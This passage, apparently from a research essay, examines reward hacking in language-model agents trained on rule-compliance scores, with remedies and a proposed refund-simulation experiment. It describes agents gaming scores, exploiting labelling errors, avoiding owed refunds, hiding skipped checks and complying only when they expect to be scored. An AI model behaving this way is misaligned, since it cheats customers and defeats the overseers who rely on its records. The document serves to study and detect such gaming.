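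The same problem could arise with temporal rules. A formula such as "the agent never mentions skipping a check" is easy to write and label, but training on it would teach the agent to stop mentioning skipped checks. A rule used in a reward should refer to tool calls and their results, so that the agent's reasoning remains available as evidence for people who investigate a run.

### What jointly rising measures leave open

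Elkoussy and Perez trained a language model agent partly on its compliance with temporal rules. During training, the compliance score rose from 0.511 to 0.770, the reward for correct answers from 0.296 to 0.728, and the reward for similarity to a correct sequence from 0.301 to 0.782. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that because all three rose together, they can rule out one kind of gaming, in which the model follows the rules but gets the wrong result. They point out that a model that maximised compliance alone could produce empty or nearly empty runs, which would not raise the other two measures.

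The argument is reasonable because an exact numerical answer is hard to fake, and the increase in correct answers is too large for empty runs to be the main explanation. But averages can't rule out gaming in a minority of runs. If 60 percent of runs became fully correct and another 10 percent became empty, all three averages could still rise.

All three measures were also part of the reward. Their agreement shows that training raised what it rewarded, but it can't reveal a problem that all three miss. A stronger test would use a separately designed measure that was left out of the reward.

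Compliance also fell on some task templates, which the averages don't show. On "filter then process" tasks, it fell from 0.707 to 0.505, while correct answers rose from none to 1 in 18. On another template, with six calls and two branches, compliance fell slightly, from 0.618 to 0.603, and correct answers rose from none to 1 in 14. These groups are small, and the changes may reflect harder attempts at the tasks rather than neglect of the rules. Pass rates for each type of rule before and after training would help distinguish the two explanations.

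The setting also made the other effects unlikely. The tools were deterministic and code read the calls, so there were few labelling errors to exploit. Every task required particular calls, so an agent that avoided them lost reward. The compliance score had no margin, so the agent could not settle near a limit. The results are good evidence that a small model can learn procedures from a temporal score, but they are of little use for predicting what it would learn from a noisy labeller or a spending cap.

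### Remedies and their weak points

Capping the reward once the margin is sufficient prevents the jump to refunding nothing. In the refund example with a penalty of 10,000, suppose each dollar of margin adds $2 to the reward up to a margin of $200, and nothing beyond that. The best target is then a margin of about $200, with about a 0.003 percent chance of a breach. Without the cap, the agent would refund nothing. With the cap, it refunds about $50 less per session than with the penalty alone. The cap hardly matters when the margin has a low weight. At $0.50 per dollar, the best margin is $156 with the cap and $159 without it.

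Rewarding compliance only when the agent has triggered the rule discourages avoidance, but it can create a new incentive to trigger rules needlessly. If the agent earns a point for every refund that it logs on time, splitting a $900 refund into nine payments of $100 earns nine points instead of one. Averaging the score over refunds removes that incentive but rewards the agent for skipping the difficult ones. A better approach is to decide before the run which actions the task requires, and to reward compliance only if the agent completes them. This works in a simulation, where the trainer knows what each customer is owed, but is harder with live customers.

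Trainers can also keep some monitors out of training and use them only to check the result. These held-out monitors can expose gaming, though not prevent it, provided that they don't share the training monitor's mistakes. Two formulas that use the same faulty labels will tend to produce the same errors, so the held-out monitor should use another labeller or, ideally, records such as the bank's list of payments.

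A held-out monitor loses its value if the trainer keeps retraining until a model passes it. Suppose the monitor wrongly passes 20 percent of models that game the score. If a trainer produces ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 89 percent, assuming the monitor's errors are independent. By keeping a model that passes, the trainer selects for one that fools both the training monitor and the held-out monitor, even though the held-out monitor was never part of the reward.

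The most ambitious remedy is to optimise against the worst plausible proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the situations that a known reference policy visits. Many possible true rewards fit that description. Their method assumes the one that is worst for the agent and trains the agent to do as well as possible under it. They prove that the trained policy's true improvement over the reference policy is at least

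r × E − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E²),

where E is the new policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's average, and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their actions over situations. The improvement is in standard deviations of the true reward.

If r = 0.8 and a new policy improves the proxy by one standard deviation, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 when χ² is 2. If the agent achieves the same gain by moving further from the reference policy, so that χ² is 5, the bound becomes 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, and the true reward may have fallen. The same increase in score therefore deserves less trust when the agent changed its behaviour more to get it.

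In five simulated environments, the method had better worst-case results than ORPO, an earlier method that trains on a single proxy and penalises distance from the reference policy. However, the guarantee requires an estimate of r, and the new policy may take only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes in the same situation. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover exploits that the reference policy never tried. Estimating χ² would also be difficult for a language model agent, because its situations are long texts that almost never repeat.

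A trainer could use a simpler version of the idea by scoring each run with several plausible labellers and using the lowest score as the reward. If the refund limit is $2,000 and two labellers read the total as $1,940 while a third reads it as $900, the reward would use the $60 margin. This gives no formal guarantee and fails when every labeller makes the same error, but an agent would need several mistakes in its favour at once to gain anything.

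### An experiment that would settle the question

Nobody needs a frontier laboratory to test whether graded scores lead to gaming. A simulated refund service would be enough, with an exact ledger of every payment and a known correct outcome for every customer. The ledger would supply the true score and never enter the reward. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Write tasks of four kinds: the customers are owed far less than the cap, almost the full cap, more than the cap (so the agent should pass the case to a person), or nothing.
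2. Give the training labeller a known and realistic gap. For example, it might overlook refunds that the agent issues as store credit. Fix the gap before training and tell the agent nothing about it.
3. Train copies of the same model with five rewards: task success alone, task success with a yes-or-no verdict, with the full margin, with a capped margin, and with a capped margin that pays only when the agent completes the required refunds.
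4. Repeat each condition with several random seeds and at least two base models.
5. Continue training well after the score levels off, and save the model at regular intervals. Skalse and colleagues describe cases where the true reward rises with the proxy at first and then collapses, so a short run could miss the problem.
6. Test every saved model on new tasks, scoring each run with both the training labeller and the ledger.

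Different measurements would separate the four effects:

| Effect | Expected pattern | Extra check |
|---|---|---|
| Settling near the limit | True margins shrink, but breaches stay rare | Retrain with ten times the penalty and see whether the margin widens |
| Avoidance | The agent pays fewer of the refunds that customers are owed | Compare tasks near the cap with tasks far below it |
| Favouring easy rules | The total score rises while some rules get worse | Report every rule separately |
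| Exploiting labelling errors | The labeller's score rises faster than the ledger's | Close the gap, retrain and see whether store credit becomes less common |

The experiment should use base models that differ in how readily they cheat before training. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat in 25 ordinary scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. An experiment with one model could therefore wrongly suggest either that agents learn to game the score or that they don't. Open-weight models would be practical to train, and researchers could choose among them with a similar test.

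The analysis also has to separate failures caused by training from failures the model already had. Yao and colleagues propose the newly rewarded failure rate, which is the hacking rate among outputs that earn more reward than the original model's output for the same question. When this exceeds the overall hacking rate, reward gains are concentrated in bad outputs. But the measure doesn't require the original output to have been good, so it can include old failures that now earn more reward. For the refund experiment, it would be better to count tasks where the original model behaved correctly, the trained model did not, and the score still rose.

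Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures which training pressures make a trait more common. It could help show whether store credit became more common because the labeller overlooked it or for an unrelated reason, such as taking fewer steps.

Some test tasks should include a notice to the agent that nobody will score the run. Baum warns that an agent may learn to follow rules only in situations that resemble safety training, and the results for DeepSeek v4 Pro show that beliefs about oversight can matter. If compliance drops on these tasks, the agent has learned to follow the rule because it expects to be scored.

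The number of test runs is manageable, since about 1,140 per condition give the usual 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in gamed runs from 2 to 4 percent. The number of training runs is the harder constraint, because all test runs of one model share whatever behaviors it happened to learn. Training two base models on each of five rewards, with five seeds per combination, already takes 50 training runs.

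Comparing the verdict and the full margin as rewards would answer the main question, whether grading makes gaming worse. If the gap between the labeller's score and the ledger's grows more under the full margin, it does. If the gap is the same under both rewards, the labeller is the problem and grading adds little risk. If true compliance keeps pace with the score under the capped margin, even late in training and on unscored tasks, a trainer would have good reason to use the capped margin for rules of this kind.
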